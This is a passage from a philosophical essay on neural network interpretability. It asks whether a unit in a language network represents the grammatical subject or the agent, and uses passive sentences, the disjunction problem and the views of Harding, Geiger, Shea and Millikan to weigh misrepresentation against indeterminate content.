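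Harding's test for misrepresentation, which checks whether correcting one property improves the output, doesn't settle which property the network represents either. Moving the unit's mark from "dog" to "cats" would probably change the answer to "are". But if the unit was the layer's only source of information about agency, the same edit would also make a probe for agency give the wrong answer, which would violate the control condition.

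### When is a response an error?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, separates the question of what fixes a state's content from the question of what makes misrepresentation possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that the two are connected. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it, and someone mistakes a small fox for a cat. The fox caused the state, so on this view the state represents "a cat or a small fox", and the person hasn't made a mistake. This is the disjunction problem. We could excuse any response by our network in the same way, by saying that the unit represents "the subject of an active sentence or the agent of a passive one".

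Geiger and colleagues show what it takes to count some of a unit's responses as errors. Suppose a unit marks the subject in 45 of 50 passive sentences and the agent in the other five. The description "it marks the subject, except in these five sentences" fits the unit exactly, so it leaves no errors. To call the five responses errors, we have to prefer the simpler but less accurate description, "it marks the subject".

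Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for that preference. The larger system may treat the responses as errors and tend to correct them, or simpler descriptions may generally predict new behaviour better. Both could apply here. Further training on "is" and "are" would probably remove the five exceptions, and a list of exceptions doesn't help predict how the unit will respond to the next passive. But if the unit had marked the agent in all 50 passives, "it marks the agent" would be both simple and exact. We could then call those responses errors only because the task required the subject.

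### Do new inputs change the content?

Someone could object that testing the network on passives creates a new task, because Harding defines representation relative to a task and its inputs. The results might then show only what the network represents in the new task.

A new input can reveal what a mechanism was already doing. Suppose a vending machine has only ever received genuine coins, and we want to know whether it checks their size or their weight. We can find out by inserting a disc with the right size and the wrong weight, because the disc doesn't change how the machine works. Passive sentences provide the same kind of evidence about the network as long as researchers keep its weights fixed. Training it on passives first would spoil the test, because the training could change what the unit responds to.

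This answers the objection for the unit's responses, but not necessarily for its content. For Shea and Millikan, the history of training fixes the content, so a passive sentence can't change it unless the network learns from that sentence. On Harding's definition, the content could be indeterminate relative to the original corpus but determinate relative to a larger one. Harding also mentions that a change in the inputs can lead to misrepresentation without any fault in the network, but notes that theorists in Neander's camp usually deny that such cases count as misrepresentation.

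Geiger and colleagues argue that we rarely want to explain behaviour on only a fixed list of inputs. They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, with both pairs matching or both differing. If the child then failed with arrows in place of faces, we would conclude that the child's internal state represents sameness only within a limited domain, if at all. We could similarly say that a unit that fails on passives represents subjecthood only in active sentences. But that wouldn't answer the original question, because the subject of an active sentence in the corpus is still always its agent.

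### Indeterminate, both or a blend

A network whose content is indeterminate differs from one that represents both properties and from one that represents a blend of them. The table shows how several possible codes would respond to "The cat is chased by the dog":

| What the layer contains | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| A unit for the subject | 1 | 0 |
| A unit for the agent | 0 | 1 |
| One unit for each | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
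| A unit that averages the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A unit that requires both | 0 | 0 |

In the original corpus, each of these units is 1 for one noun and 0 for the other, so the codes look alike.

Researchers could detect a two-unit code even without passive sentences, by setting the units to different values for the same noun. If the choice of verb depends on one unit and the answer to "Who did it?" depends on the other, the network uses them separately. Nothing in the corpus produces this combination, so the later layers might respond unpredictably, but a clear result would be strong evidence that the network represents both properties. Each representation could then be right or wrong independently of the other.

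The unit that averages the two properties also has a definite content, which could be how typical a subject the noun is. This resembles the functionalist idea that subjecthood is a matter of degree. The last row resembles Nicholas Agar's proposal that the frog represents small, dark, moving food, which combines the visible features with the useful property of being food.

If we don't know which row describes our network, testing it on passive sentences can tell us. What the unit represents is indeterminate only if the question would remain open even after we knew how the unit responds to every sentence and how the later layers use it. This might be true of the unit in the second row if the network learned only to choose between "is" and "are", because the unit responds to agents but was useful for marking subjects. A failure to control for agency in a corpus without passives is poor evidence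 of indeterminacy, since no edit could have succeeded there whatever the unit represented.
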